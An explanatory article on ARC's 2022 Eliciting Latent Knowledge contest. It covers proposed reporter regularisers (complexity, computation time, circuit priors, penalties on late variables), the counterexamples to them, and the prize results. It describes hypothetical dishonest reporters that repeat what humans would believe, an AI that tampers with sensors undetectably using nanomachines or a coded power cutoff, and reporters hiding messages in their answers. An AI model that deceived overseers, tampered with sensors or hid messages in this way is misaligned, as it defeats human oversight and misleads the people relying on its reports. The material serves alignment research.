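# Proposals for regularising reporters in the 2022 eliciting latent knowledge contest, and the counterexamples to them

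## The problem the contest set and how entries were judged

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. A model that has learned to predict the world may represent facts that people cannot check. The problem is how to train it to report what it knows, even though a model that only tells people what they would believe anyway scores equally well in training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group. They described a series of training methods and, for each, a situation in which it could produce a dishonest model. In January 2022 ARC opened a contest with cash prizes for methods that would still produce an honest model in those situations.

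Many entries proposed regularisers. Training adjusts a model to minimise a number called the loss, and a regulariser is an extra term in that loss. In these entries, the term depends on how the model computes its answers or on how the answers relate to one another, so it can distinguish between two models whose answers are equally accurate. The difficulty is finding a term that reliably favours the honest model.

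### The SmartVault

In the running example, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond with many actuators that can work together in complicated ways to stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system does. The core of that system is the *predictor*, a model that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video looks best.

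The search therefore selects action sequences whose predicted videos look good. Some of these sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or hang a picture of it in front of the lens, and the predicted video is the same. The predictor must have represented the swap or the picture somewhere in its internal state to predict the video correctly, and that information is the latent knowledge in the problem's name. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every sensor. They would also rather not have an AI searching for such plans.

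They propose instead to attach a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know, so during training a weak AI runs the vault. Its plans are simple enough for a person to follow, any tampering is plain to see, and the reporter is trained on human answers about those scenes. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI produces plans that nobody can follow.

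### Two reporters with the same score

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the predictor works. Christiano and colleagues suppose, for simplicity, that it uses a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The net has nodes for the action sequence and for the first and second parts of the video. The other nodes can stand for anything from the diamond's presence in the room to the voltage on a wire. To make a prediction, the predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, computes a joint probability distribution over all the other nodes, and reads off the second part of the video. The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer values for their nodes, and answer from the nodes relevant to the question.

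The two nets may use different concepts, which is called an ontology mismatch. The predictor might have a node for every point in space that records what is at that point, while the human has one node for the diamond's location, with values like "Inside the SmartVault" or "Out of the country". An honest reporter would search the points for the diamond and set the human's node to match. A reporter that computes every human node from the predictor's nodes in this way is called a *direct translator*.

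The *human simulator* ignores everything in the predictor except the actions and the two parts of the video. It runs the human's own inference on these, so it gives the answer a person would reach after watching the predicted video. If a thief has hung a convincing picture over the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

The training data contains no such scene. It includes only examples in which people can tell what happened, so the human's belief matches the truth and both reporters answer every question correctly. Their losses are therefore identical, and their answers don't determine which reporter will result from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower the loss.

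The direct translator and the human simulator tie when every label is correct, but labelling errors give the wrong reporter, the human simulator, a better score. Suppose that people label 10,000 scenes and get five wrong because a trick fooled them. The direct translator gives the true answer in those five scenes and is penalised for it. The simulator reproduces whatever a person would conclude, so it copies the five mistakes and keeps a perfect score. It is in effect the right model of how the labels were produced.

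Christiano and colleagues list several remedies for labelling errors, including applying a loss only where a person is confident that an answer is clearly worse than some alternative, and training an AI critic to point out how a label could be mistaken. They then assume clean labels. They reason that training can produce the simulator even with perfect data, and that a method which favoured the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate some small number of errors, though nobody can know how small until such a method exists.

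### Why better data does not break the tie

The obvious fix is to collect examples on which the two reporters disagree. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then supply the labels, since the operator knows the plan. This catches a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that does the best possible inference in the human Bayes net. If a person could have thought of exploiting any of a hundred software flaws, that reporter checks for all hundred and matches the operator's labels, but it still misses an attack that relies on physics no person knows.

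AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but this may take too much computation. ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor without it, because otherwise developers would have a reason to skip it. Gradient descent may need less computation to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process that leaves people understanding the result. A third idea is to search directly for the revision of the human net that predicts best and have people adopt it. In the worst case, the best net contains no node for a diamond or a robber, so nobody can use it to label anything except the video.

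After this series of failures, "human simulator" has a wider meaning than it did at the start. It covers a reporter that imitates people with the best AI help the budget allows, so a contest entry that only offered the human labellers more help did not overcome the existing objections.

### The form of a regulariser

If accurate answers cannot separate the two reporters, something about how they produce the answers has to. The general recipe is

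loss = answer loss + λ × regulariser

where λ (lambda) is a number that sets how much the extra term counts; the pseudocode in the report uses 0.1. In each training step the procedure samples a scene, has a person pose a question with an unambiguous answer, runs the reporter on the predictor's internal state, and adds the two terms. A penalty enters with a plus sign, and a reward is a penalty with the sign reversed.

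With clean labels, the two reporters have the same answer loss, so only the regulariser distinguishes them. If its value is D on the direct translator and H on the human simulator, training favours the translator over the simulator exactly when D < H, for any positive λ. If mistakes in the labels give the simulator an advantage of e in answer loss, the condition becomes λ × (H − D) > e. Training can therefore tolerate more label error when the regulariser separates the reporters widely or when λ is larger, though too large a λ would push training to sacrifice accurate answers for a lower penalty.

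Each proposal depends on D being smaller than H, which often seems true at first. A counterexample need only describe a predictor and a human for which D is larger than H, or a third reporter that is as dishonest as the simulator and has a penalty lower than D.

### Builder and breaker

ARC tests strategies on paper, as a game between two roles. The *builder* proposes a way of training. The *breaker* describes a test case by specifying how the predictor works and how people answer questions. The builder names the reporter that training should produce in that case, and the breaker names a bad one that it might produce. The builder can then object that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter after all, and can demand more detail to show this. If the objection holds, the breaker needs another test case; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy. Training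 only on easy questions loses in one round, with the two Bayes nets as the test case and the human simulator as the bad reporter.

The breaker has to show only that the failure is possible, not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues concede that real models are messier than Bayes nets, but a predictor that worked like one would be neither illogical nor physically impossible. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which the Alignment Research Center posted before the contest, explicitly puts the burden of proof on the builder, who has to show that a given worry is impossible. The standard is this strict for fear that a method that works on systems of human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little time left to find another. The report acknowledges that optimists expect such cases never to come up in practice.

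A counterexample counts only if the trained model gives a bad answer despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues divide this condition into three claims that the breaker must make.

The model must understand the question. It counts as understanding it if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question asked to clarify the terms.

A counterexample counts only if the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a question people can easily understand, in a typical case. For example, the reporter might say the diamond is still there after a thief has quickly swapped it for a fake and run off with the original. The example would not count if the thief had replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time with fresh carbon over many years, because people could argue about whether the diamond was still there.

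The model must also know that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues rely on informal signs of knowledge rather than a formal definition. The strongest sign is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event but answers that the event didn't happen. More exactly, some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact and account for part of the model's low prediction loss. A predictor meets this description if it predicts a diamond on camera *because* a fake will be there.

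These conditions keep disputes about borderline cases out of the game. They also make the human simulator a difficult problem for proposals, because it fails on even the plainest questions, however well the predictor understands the world.

### The contest's rules and the nine features

Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, told readers on 5 January that the contest was starting that week. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* sets out the terms. To win, a strategy had to handle every counterexample already on record, so that the breaker could defeat it only by specifying something new about the test case, but it did not have to solve the problem. Any proposal that met this requirement earned $5,000. ARC offered the top prize of $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either looked sufficiently promising or took a new idea to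 break. It offered intermediate sums for promising ideas it already knew and for entries that included their own new counterexample. If several people submitted the same idea, ARC could publish it with a counterexample, which later entries also had to handle.

ARC first planned to judge entries as they arrived until the end of January, according to wording quoted in a reader's comment on the copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals* on the discussion site LessWrong. The deadline later became 15 February. ARC also paid for four proposals that predated the contest: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit.

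The record of counterexamples listed nine features of one test case involving two Bayes nets, the predictor's and the AI-assisted human's. An entry had to work when all nine features held at once, or argue that some of them were impossible or incompatible.

1. The concepts in the two nets can differ without limit, so that merely specifying the correct translation may take a very complex function.
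2. The human's net is simpler than the predictor's, by as wide a margin as the breaker likes.
3. The predictor's net can be of any size, and a single human concept depends on a fixed fraction of it. Direct translation can therefore need any amount of computation.
4. Inference in the human's net is easy, at least to the standard that the human simulator needs in order to answer as well as the direct translator. No human questioner can think of a question that forces it into hard work, although the designer of the training method might find a trick that does.
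5. In some situations a model can tell what the human will believe about a question before it can tell the true answer.
6. Large as it is, the predictor's net has a short description, shorter than the human's net by any margin.
7. For some action sequences the predictor correctly foresees tampering while nothing looks suspicious to the human.
8. After the tampering there may be no further action that would reveal it, because a convincing simulation has taken the place of the camera and the actuators.
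9. Some sequences that lead to undetectable tampering have no similarity, to human eyes, with those that lead to visible tampering, and nobody could turn their early steps into a visible attempt.

The predictor's net can be more complex than the human's and still have a shorter description. In physics, for example, a few laws applied to every atom in a room take little space to write down, but the resulting network of variables is enormous, and picking out "a diamond" in it can be complicated.

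The first six features cover the ways the regularisers in the ARC report fail. Severe mismatch and a simple human net together count against penalising a reporter's complexity. Translation that takes a lot of computation, together with easy human inference, counts against penalising its computation time. A predictor that computes the human's belief before the truth defeats a penalty on reading variables that the predictor computes late. The short description defeats the penalty on reporters that give plausible answers with many different predictors.

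The last three answer a different kind of proposal, which uses additional sensors or experiments to expose tampering. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) imagines an AI that has secretly built an army of tiny machines, which take apart the objects in the room and leave imitations. If someone cracks an egg to test whether it is real, the machines supply the sound and the yolk. Another idea was to detect covert tampering by its similarity to overt tampering, since a small change to a plan that fakes the video should make the fake bad enough to notice. ARC's counterexample is an AI that first installs a device that cuts the power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing even one of those actions prevents the tampering altogether, so small changes to the plan never produce visible tampering.

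In the contest post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wrote that it suspected better data alone would not solve ELK, and that the loss probably needed a term that depended on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. Entrants who proposed such a term were to have in mind at least one concrete case, with all nine features present, in which they could confirm that the term favoured the direct translator. ARC also described the breaker's favourite move, which was to look for a model that deliberately chose its outputs to minimise whatever loss the entrant proposed. An entry had to explain why training would not produce such a model, or why the method would work even if it did.

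### Awards

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first judged the 30 proposals that 25 people had submitted before 14 January. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards. Sam Marks received $20,000. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton and an entrant known only as P received $10,000 each. Maria Shakhova received $5,000, and a joint proposal from Hilton and Holly Mandel received another $5,000. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 more, but he could not take the money because he sat on ARC's board.

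The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals by the close of the contest. Its post *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, and most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. The post groups the prize-winning proposals into families.

| Family of proposals | Authors |
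|---|---|
| Train a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI | Hoagy Cunningham; Gary Dunkerley; Gabor Fuisz; Curtis Huebner; Holden Karnofsky; Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar; Dmitrii Krasheninnikov; James Lucassen; John Maxwell; Edmund Mills; James Payor; Mary Phuong; Andreas Robinson; Stefan Schouten; Carl Shulman; Simon Skade |
| Require the reporter to be continuous | Sam Marks |
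| Penalise a reporter for reading too much of the predictor | Bryan Chen; Jacob Hilton; Holden Karnofsky; Thane Ruthenis; Maria Shakhova; Kevin Wang |
| Give the reporter only a compressed version of the predictor's state | Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer; P |
| Alter the predictor's state by way of the reporter and check the answers that follow | Abram Demski |
| Train reporters one after another for stronger and stronger predictors | Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas; Oam Patel; Derek Shiller |

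The table does not list every winner; Viteri, for example, is missing. The post also describes one more prize-winning family of proposals, in which a model of human inference does part of the predictor's work, but does not name its authors.

ARC published a counterexample to every family in the table, including those with prize-winning entries. A prize meant that the counterexample needed an assumption beyond the nine features. Among the entries that rewarded a reporter for being useful to another AI, some won prizes and others received honorable mentions. Some failed because a reporter could hide messages in the phrasing of its answers. ARC held that this channel is essentially always open, so pointing it out assumed nothing new, and gave these entries an honorable mention. Others closed the channel, and to break them ARC had to suppose that a reporter could efficiently hide messages in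 its choice among possible worlds that all fit the video. This was a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so these entries won prizes.

Some proposals that penalised the reporter for reading too much of the predictor were defeated by a technically different argument with the same structure as one already on record. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found it ambiguous whether these deserved a prize, but most of them had other components that took more work to defeat, so the question did not need settling. ARC admits that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. It adds that many entries with interesting ideas did not win, so the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

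## Penalising complexity and computation time

The first two regularisers that Christiano and colleagues consider penalise a reporter for its size and for the time it takes to answer. The hope is that imitating a person's reasoning takes more work than reading off a fact that the predictor has already computed. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. Their theorem does not imply that a term based on a model's internals will do better.

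### Complexity

The human simulator answers as a person would, so it has to contain the human's entire Bayes net, a procedure for inference in it, and a way to extract the video from the predictor's state. The direct translator needs only a dictionary that matches each human concept to features of the predictor. It doesn't have to represent how the human concepts affect one another. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the direct translator.

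The pseudocode in the ARC report uses the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters as its measure of complexity. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is the most realistic measure and mention alternatives, such as stopping training early. They leave the choice open because they expect one counterexample to defeat essentially all of them.

A complexity penalty is powerful when two reporters are equally accurate on the training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description, meaning the model plus whatever it fails to predict. A model that takes 1,000 extra bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit per example is worth choosing once there are more than 10,000 examples. If two reporters answer every training question correctly, the more complex one saves nothing per example, so no amount of data offsets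 its extra length. According to the same paper, a preference for simplicity can favour a misleading shortcut when data is scarce, because the shortcut is the most compact explanation of the sample. If the human simulator is the simpler reporter, it is such a shortcut, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

Christiano and colleagues also consider training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for one precise question, such as where the diamonds are. A translator for that question needs only a few dictionary entries, while a simulator needs most of the human's net to answer any question well. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because developers could require a general reporter to agree with it.

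The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on the human's net, which stays the same size whatever the predictor looks like, while the translator's depends on how much the predictor's net differs from the human's. To answer how many people are in a room, the translator needs a description of a person in the predictor's terms. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, that description is in terms of rigid bodies. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer may make the description longer. At some point the description of a person alone is longer than the whole human model, and the penalty favours the simulator even for a single narrow question.

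Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not very realistic and that physics cannot have endless layers. But they think other mismatches could have the same effect, and note that the internal workings of existing neural networks already look complex enough to make translation long.

### Computation time

A time penalty either adds the reporter's running time to the loss or caps the running time. Looking up an answer should be quick, whereas the simulator has to run inference through the human's net to answer even one question.

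A large predictor is a problem here too. Suppose translation takes 0.001 × N steps for a predictor with N variables, because each answer uses a thousandth of them, and simulating a human always takes a million steps.

| Variables in the predictor | Steps to translate | Steps to simulate a human |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10 trillion | 10 billion | 1 million |

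The penalty favours the translator if the net has fewer than a billion variables, and the simulator if it has more. The ARC report's example of a large net has 10 trillion variables, which makes the translator 10,000 times slower than the simulator. Adjusting λ, the weight on the penalty, cannot change which one it favours.

### The Game of Life example

Christiano and colleagues make the argument more exact using the Game of Life, a toy universe devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

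The people in this universe cannot see single cells, only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. But the predictor has learned the true rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, discards the histories that conflict with the counts so far, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and uses them to predict later counts.

The humans explain the counts with seven types of object. For example, type D has size 5 and moves diagonally, while type E has size 13 and moves faster along a row or column. The humans classify confusing regions as "active" or "stable". An active region grows and shrinks at random, turns stable on 10% of steps and emits a D on 2% of steps. Human inference works like the predictor's, except that it runs over histories of objects. It gives a low probability to objects behaving unusually.

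Each familiar object is really a precise pattern of cells; a D is what Game of Life enthusiasts call a glider. Every question asks for the probability that a certain place contains a certain object at a certain time. In simplified pseudocode, the direct translator is:

```
pattern = cells that make up the object
total = 0
for each grid history g the predictor considers:
    if g shows pattern at that place and time:
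        total += probability of g
return total
```

The human simulator is:

```
total = 0
for each grid history g the predictor considers:
    counts = live cells per block in g
    for each object history h a human infers from counts:
        if h has the object at that place and time:
            total += probability of g × probability of h
return total
```

The simulator uses the grid history only to obtain the counts. If two histories produce the same counts, it gives the same answer for both, even if only one of them contains a glider.

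Christiano and colleagues compare the reporters' complexity by looking at the one component of each that could become long. The translator needs the table of patterns, and a pattern with twice as many cells takes twice as much space to write down. The simulator needs the rules for how objects behave, such as how fast an E travels and how often active regions emit one. Christiano and colleagues expect these rules to grow more slowly than the number of cells, since even a huge spaceship can move in a straight line at constant speed.

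The same is true of running time. The translator has to check every cell in an object's pattern to recognise the object. The simulator has to check whether a history of objects fits the counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that larger objects come with coarser observations, so the simulator's checking time also grows more slowly than the number of cells. With large enough objects, the simulator is both shorter and faster than the translator.

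The listed objects have at most 13 cells, and a table of such small patterns would probably be shorter than the human's rules. The counterexample needs much larger objects. It also depends on growth rates that are assumed rather than derived, which the builder and breaker game allows.

### Reusing the predictor's inference

The time penalty is harder to defeat than the complexity penalty, for a reason that the illustration with a fixed million steps leaves out. Inference in a realistic Bayes net is seldom finished after a set number of steps. A reporter that runs longer can usually find better answers, so the simulator's computation time depends on how well it has to answer. The simulator has to do its own inference in the human's net, while the translator can reuse the extensive inference that the predictor has already done to predict the video. The time saved may grow with the predictor,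 so the time penalty may continue to favour the translator.

The counterexample works only if inference in the human's net is easy enough on the training questions. Exact inference is infeasible in general, because the world contains problems whose difficulty grows exponentially. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which the simulator would take far too long to decrypt.

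But this doesn't help the translator, because the predictor cannot break the code either and has no decrypted text to pass on. Both reporters fail, so the question does not separate them. A training question favours the translator only if the predictor has solved it and the simulator cannot solve it without a lot of computation. People must also know the answer in order to label it. Such questions are hard to find, because those that people can answer confidently often require little computation in the human's net.

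Even with a suitable set of questions, training might find a change to the simulator that saves more time than switching to translation, and so produce some other reporter. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless say that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the others, and that they cannot rule out a clever dataset on which translation has a large enough advantage. They also think the fastest reporter would solve the hardest part of the problem, even if it were not fully honest, provided it contained the instructions for translation and used them as a shortcut. They discuss combining such a reporter with another training method, imitative generalisation.

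Many counterexamples to contest entries rely on easy human inference, one of the nine features. The Alignment Research Center repeatedly starts with a human simulator that is much simpler and faster than translation, modifies it to satisfy the new penalty, and argues that it is still simpler and faster. A convincing argument that human simulation is complex and slow would therefore weaken many of these counterexamples.

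Such an argument might come from the AI help that the simulated people receive. The Alignment Research Center accepts that a reporter imitating these people might be too slow or too complex, or might even answer every question correctly. To rely on this, an entrant would need a new argument that the complexity is real and that it matters for predicting the training labels. The forum post *structural proxies* makes the opposite guess, that extrapolating the most sophisticated world model people might develop could be much easier than using the one a superhuman AI will learn. Neither view has been proved.

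### Speed priors

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, has examined the time penalty as a speed prior. A prior ranks possible models by how probable they are before any data comes in, and a speed prior ranks faster models higher. Hubinger finds the argument from reused inference plausible but fragile.

Hubinger's main objection to penalising computation time is that, if the penalty is strong enough, the best reporter is a lookup table that stores the answer to every training question and is useless on new ones. Preventing this requires a penalty on complexity as well, but in ARC's worst case the translator can be arbitrarily more complex than the simulator. Hubinger writes that he has found many extra terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none that works without a preference for simplicity.

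He also worries that speed priors generalise badly. For example, a model might be trained to predict spheres bouncing around a box, using data in which each sphere hits only its near neighbours. A speed prior would favour a model that checks only for local collisions, which fits the training data but fails when the spheres mix. More varied data would reduce this problem but would not show how to balance speed against simplicity.

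One reader objected that a lookup table is not always the fastest option. If speed means the number of layers of logic gates between input and output, a table with n entries needs about log n layers, while a function that only checks whether a number is odd needs a constant number. Hubinger replied that any realistic task would need more layers than the table does. He had also cited double descent as evidence against choosing the smallest network that fits the training data. Double descent is the finding that a network's performance on new data often gets worse near the size at which it can just fit its training data, then improves again at larger sizes. Another reader answered that these experiments vary a network's width, which leaves its speed largely unchanged if its depth stays the same. Hubinger suggested a similar reply to his own argument, that penalising depth alone seems compatible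 with good performance. He remained sceptical that speed could solve ELK by itself but expected that a move towards faster models would probably make AI safer.

### A circuit prior with an extra term

In 2022 Hubinger and Kate Woolverton proposed making the translator more likely to be learned by penalising the number of gates in a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of logic gates. Longer descriptions and longer computations both require more gates, so there is no need to tune the balance between two separate penalties. They found none of the contest's approaches much more compelling than this measure.

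They start with the gate count and some checks that the reporter's answers are consistent, and then add a term for how much the reporter reveals about the predictor. A translator works only if the predictor stores particular facts in particular places, so anyone who knows the translator knows a lot about the predictor. A simulator reveals little more than that the predictor contains a model of a human. They call the result the circuit distillation prior. Among accurate and consistent reporters, it favours the one with the lowest value of

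score = gates in the reporter − gates in the smallest predictor with which the reporter still answers correctly

For the translator, the smallest such predictor is usually the real one. For the simulator, it is only the part of the predictor that models humans. Let T and S be the sizes of the translator and the simulator, M the size of the predictor, and H the size of its human part. The translator is favoured when T < S + (M − H). Without the extra term, the condition would be T < S.

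As a made-up example, suppose the predictor has 10 million gates, 1 million of which model humans, while the translator has 12 million and the simulator 5 million. A penalty on gate count alone favours the simulator. With the extra term, the translator scores 12 − 10 = 2 million and the simulator 5 − 1 = 4 million, so the penalty favours the translator. But a translator with 20 million gates would score 10 million, and the penalty would favour the simulator again, so ARC's worst case still applies if translation is complex enough relative to the predictor.

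A dishonest reporter could also try to look specific by containing a copy of part of the predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever the predictor it is given differs from that copy. This gains nothing, because each gate it checks adds at least one gate to the reporter and only one to the smallest predictor that passes. A more efficient test could change the result. If 3 million gates were enough to confirm the identity of the whole predictor, the simulator would score 5 + 3 − 10 = −2 million and win. Hubinger and Woolverton argue that such a test would be very hard to build, since it would have to confirm the whole predictor by examining only a small part of it, but they cannot rule it out.

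Their analysis assumes that the translator is larger than the predictor. They regard a smaller translator as the easier case, because a simulator would need roughly as much computation as the predictor to match the translator's answers. ARC's counterexample contradicts this by supposing that human inference can be good enough on the training questions with an amount of computation that does not grow with the predictor. The extra term therefore helps the translator but does not establish how hard the simulator's inference has to be.

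### How complex can translation be?

Abram Demski, one of the contest's prizewinners, asked whether ELK makes sense if translation can need unlimited computation. No training procedure can find a reporter too complex for it to search for. Demski therefore looked for a definition of the predictor's knowledge that would limit the difficulty, and described three levels, starting with the hardest.

At level 3, the predictor counts as knowing whatever anyone could infer from its activity. This is too broad, because a predictor that represents how a row of dominoes is set up would count as knowing how they fall, even if it had never computed that. The reporter would then have to compute it.

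Level 2 counts only what is computationally within reach. A person with a book that explains a sorting algorithm can use the algorithm, but a person with an encrypted copy of the book cannot. Demski says that a fact is L-known if some program can read the predictor's computation and report the fact, with

K + log T < L

where K is the program's length and T its running time. The program may decline to answer in some situations but must be right whenever it does answer. A program of length 6 that runs for 8 steps has a total of 6 + 3 = 9, using logarithms to base 2.

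This sum combines the two quantities that ARC's baseline penalties use, but it gives time very little weight. In the earlier illustration with 10 trillion variables, translation took 10 billion steps and simulation a million. Their logarithms are about 33 and 20, so being 10,000 times slower adds only 13 units to the sum. If developers used this sum as a penalty, the length of the dictionary would usually determine which reporter it favoured.

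A short, fast program can still be very hard to find. Level 1 is meant to solve this by requiring the predictor to know what it knows. Demski suggests that deceiving someone takes some awareness that one could have told the truth, and that this awareness might help training find the honest reporter. He had no formal definition of this level.

Paul Christiano replied that translation can be arbitrarily complex without being arbitrarily complex *relative to the predictor*. For example, the reporter might always be 0.1% as complex as the predictor, and so grow without limit only because the predictor does. If knowledge means information the predictor uses to lower its loss, the translator should need no more than the relevant part of the predictor plus something for the human's concepts. Training the two together could then be only slightly more demanding than training the predictor alone.

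Christiano's bound limits the penalty on an honest reporter, but it does not make the baseline penalties select one. The illustration above already fixes the honest reporter at 0.1% of the predictor, and the penalties still favour the simulator once the predictor has more than a billion variables. A later writer on the same forum, whom Hubinger and the researcher Leo Gao mentored, doubted the bound itself, because the predictor might represent the diamond's location and the vault's walls but never compute whether the diamond is inside the vault. A useful reporter would then have to do that calculation itself, and there is no obvious limit to how complex such calculations can become.

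Gao raised a different problem with any rule that ranks reporters without regard to the predictor. Two predictors can forecast the same video while only one represents the theft behind it, and a reporter that is honest about one may be dishonest about the other. He concluded that the choice of reporter must depend on the predictor. One reader questioned this, arguing that a translator built for one predictor would probably produce gibberish when attached to another, not the answers of a human simulator.

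## Penalising dependence on variables computed late in the prediction

The time penalty counts only the reporter's own computation. By the time a question arrives, the predictor has computed its whole internal state, including the finished video, and the reporter can read any of it without adding to the penalty. This helps the human simulator, which needs little besides the finished video. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest counting the predictor's computation too, so that reading a value the predictor computes late adds more to the penalty than reading one it computes early.

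### Why an honest answer can come early

The predictor computes the predicted video last. Variables computed near the end are called downstream, and those computed near the beginning are called upstream. A reporter that depends on the video itself is suspicious, because the video is what a person would look at. An honest reporter should instead use the variables that represent the diamond, which the predictor computes before the video.

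The difference is easiest to see in a predictor that simulates the vault moment by moment. To answer a question about time T, the direct translator needs the simulation only up to time T, while the human simulator needs all of it, because people watch the video to the end and a late clue could change their minds.

For example, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. Long afterwards the screen rips, and anyone watching can tell that there was a theft. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes it. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether anything will reveal the theft. Because the rip lets people label the scene correctly, the scene can appear in the training data. Both reporters answer it correctly and differ only in how much of the prediction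 they need.

### Charging for what the reporter reads

In one form of the penalty, the reporter chooses which of the predictor's activations to read. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally on a given input. For each question, the reporter pays

penalty = P + R

where P is the computation the predictor needed to produce all the activations that the reporter reads, and R is the reporter's own computation. Training lowers the average over many questions, so a reporter can stop early on an easy question and read further on a hard one. The scheme resembles attaching a question-answering output to every layer of a network and preferring the outputs on earlier layers, which is close to what later experiments with probes do.

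Without R, a reporter could avoid the penalty by redoing the predictor's computation itself. Suppose the predictor takes 100 steps to produce the video and represents the theft by step 40. The direct translator does 5 steps of its own work and the human simulator does 2. The penalty P + R is then 40 + 5 = 45 for the translator and 100 + 2 = 102 for the simulator. If the penalty were P alone, either reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and random draws, which take no steps to compute, and then rerun all 100 steps itself. Both would have a penalty of zero, so the penalty would no longer separate them.

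This penalty works in the example where the plain time penalty failed, a predictor with 10 trillion variables. Suppose that each variable takes one step to compute and that the predictor represents the theft after computing 40% of them. The translator's penalty is 4 trillion steps for reading and 10 billion for translating, or 4.01 trillion in total. The simulator's is 10 trillion for reading the video and a million for its own inference. Making the predictor larger raises both penalties in roughly the same proportion, so the simulator no longer gets the lower penalty just because human inference takes little computation.

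The translator's advantage depends on when the predictor represents the theft. If that happened within the last thousandth of the variables, the translator's lower penalty for reading would not make up for its higher penalty for translating, and the simulator would again have the lower total penalty.

### Giving the reporter only the noise

The pseudocode published by Christiano and colleagues gets the same effect without keeping a record of what the reporter reads. It assumes that the predictor is a variational autoencoder, a model that first generates a list of numbers describing the situation and then generates the observations from that list. The list, called z, is the internal state that a reporter would normally read. Three networks are involved:

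- The prediction network sees the first part of the video and the actions, and gives a probability distribution over z.
- The posterior network also sees the second part of the video, and gives a distribution over z that reflects what happened.
- The observation network turns z into the second part of the video.

Training makes the generated video match the real one and penalises the gap between the two distributions over z. In effect, one distribution describes what the model predicts will happen, and the other describes what it infers did happen.

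The networks that generate z do so one number at a time, and each number can depend on all the earlier ones. At each step, the network draws a random number from a bell curve and converts it into the next entry of z. Together, these random numbers are the noise, ε (epsilon). The noise and the network's inputs determine z, so the noise contains everything needed to recover the state, even though none of the state has been computed yet.

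For example, suppose z records the position of a thief wandering along a corridor, where each position is the last one plus a random step. If the first three steps are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4 metres, the thief is 0.7 metres from the start after the third. Someone who has only the list of steps must add three numbers to find this position, and a hundred to find the position after the hundredth step. A real predictor's computations are much more complicated than addition, but computing a late value likewise requires the values before it.

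The reporter receives ε in place of z, and the regulariser is simply its running time:

```
z, noise = the state for this scene, and the random numbers behind it
answer = reporter(question, noise, first part of video, actions)
loss = answer loss + λ × time the reporter took to answer
```

To use any part of the state, the reporter must rerun the part of the predictor that produces it. The direct translator reruns the prediction as far as the theft, while the human simulator reruns all of it and then generates the video. A single time penalty now covers both P and R, which removes the loophole because everything the reporter recomputes counts towards the penalty.

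An early version of the pseudocode gave the reporter only the question and the noise. Readers asked how it could learn anything from these, since the same noise leads to different states when the vault starts out differently. The current version also gives it the actions and the first part of the video.

The pseudocode still has a gap, but it looks repairable and doesn't seem to undermine the idea. The noise comes from the posterior network, which receives the second part of the video, while the reporter does not. To rebuild the state, the reporter needs the random numbers that would make the *prediction* network produce it. A developer could find them by going through z in order and solving for the random number behind each entry.

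For training to change the running time, the reporter's parameters must also control how long it spends on an input, and gradient descent needs a quantity that varies smoothly with those parameters. In practice, developers would calculate the time from the reporter's architecture and input instead of measuring it with a clock.

### When belief is settled before the truth

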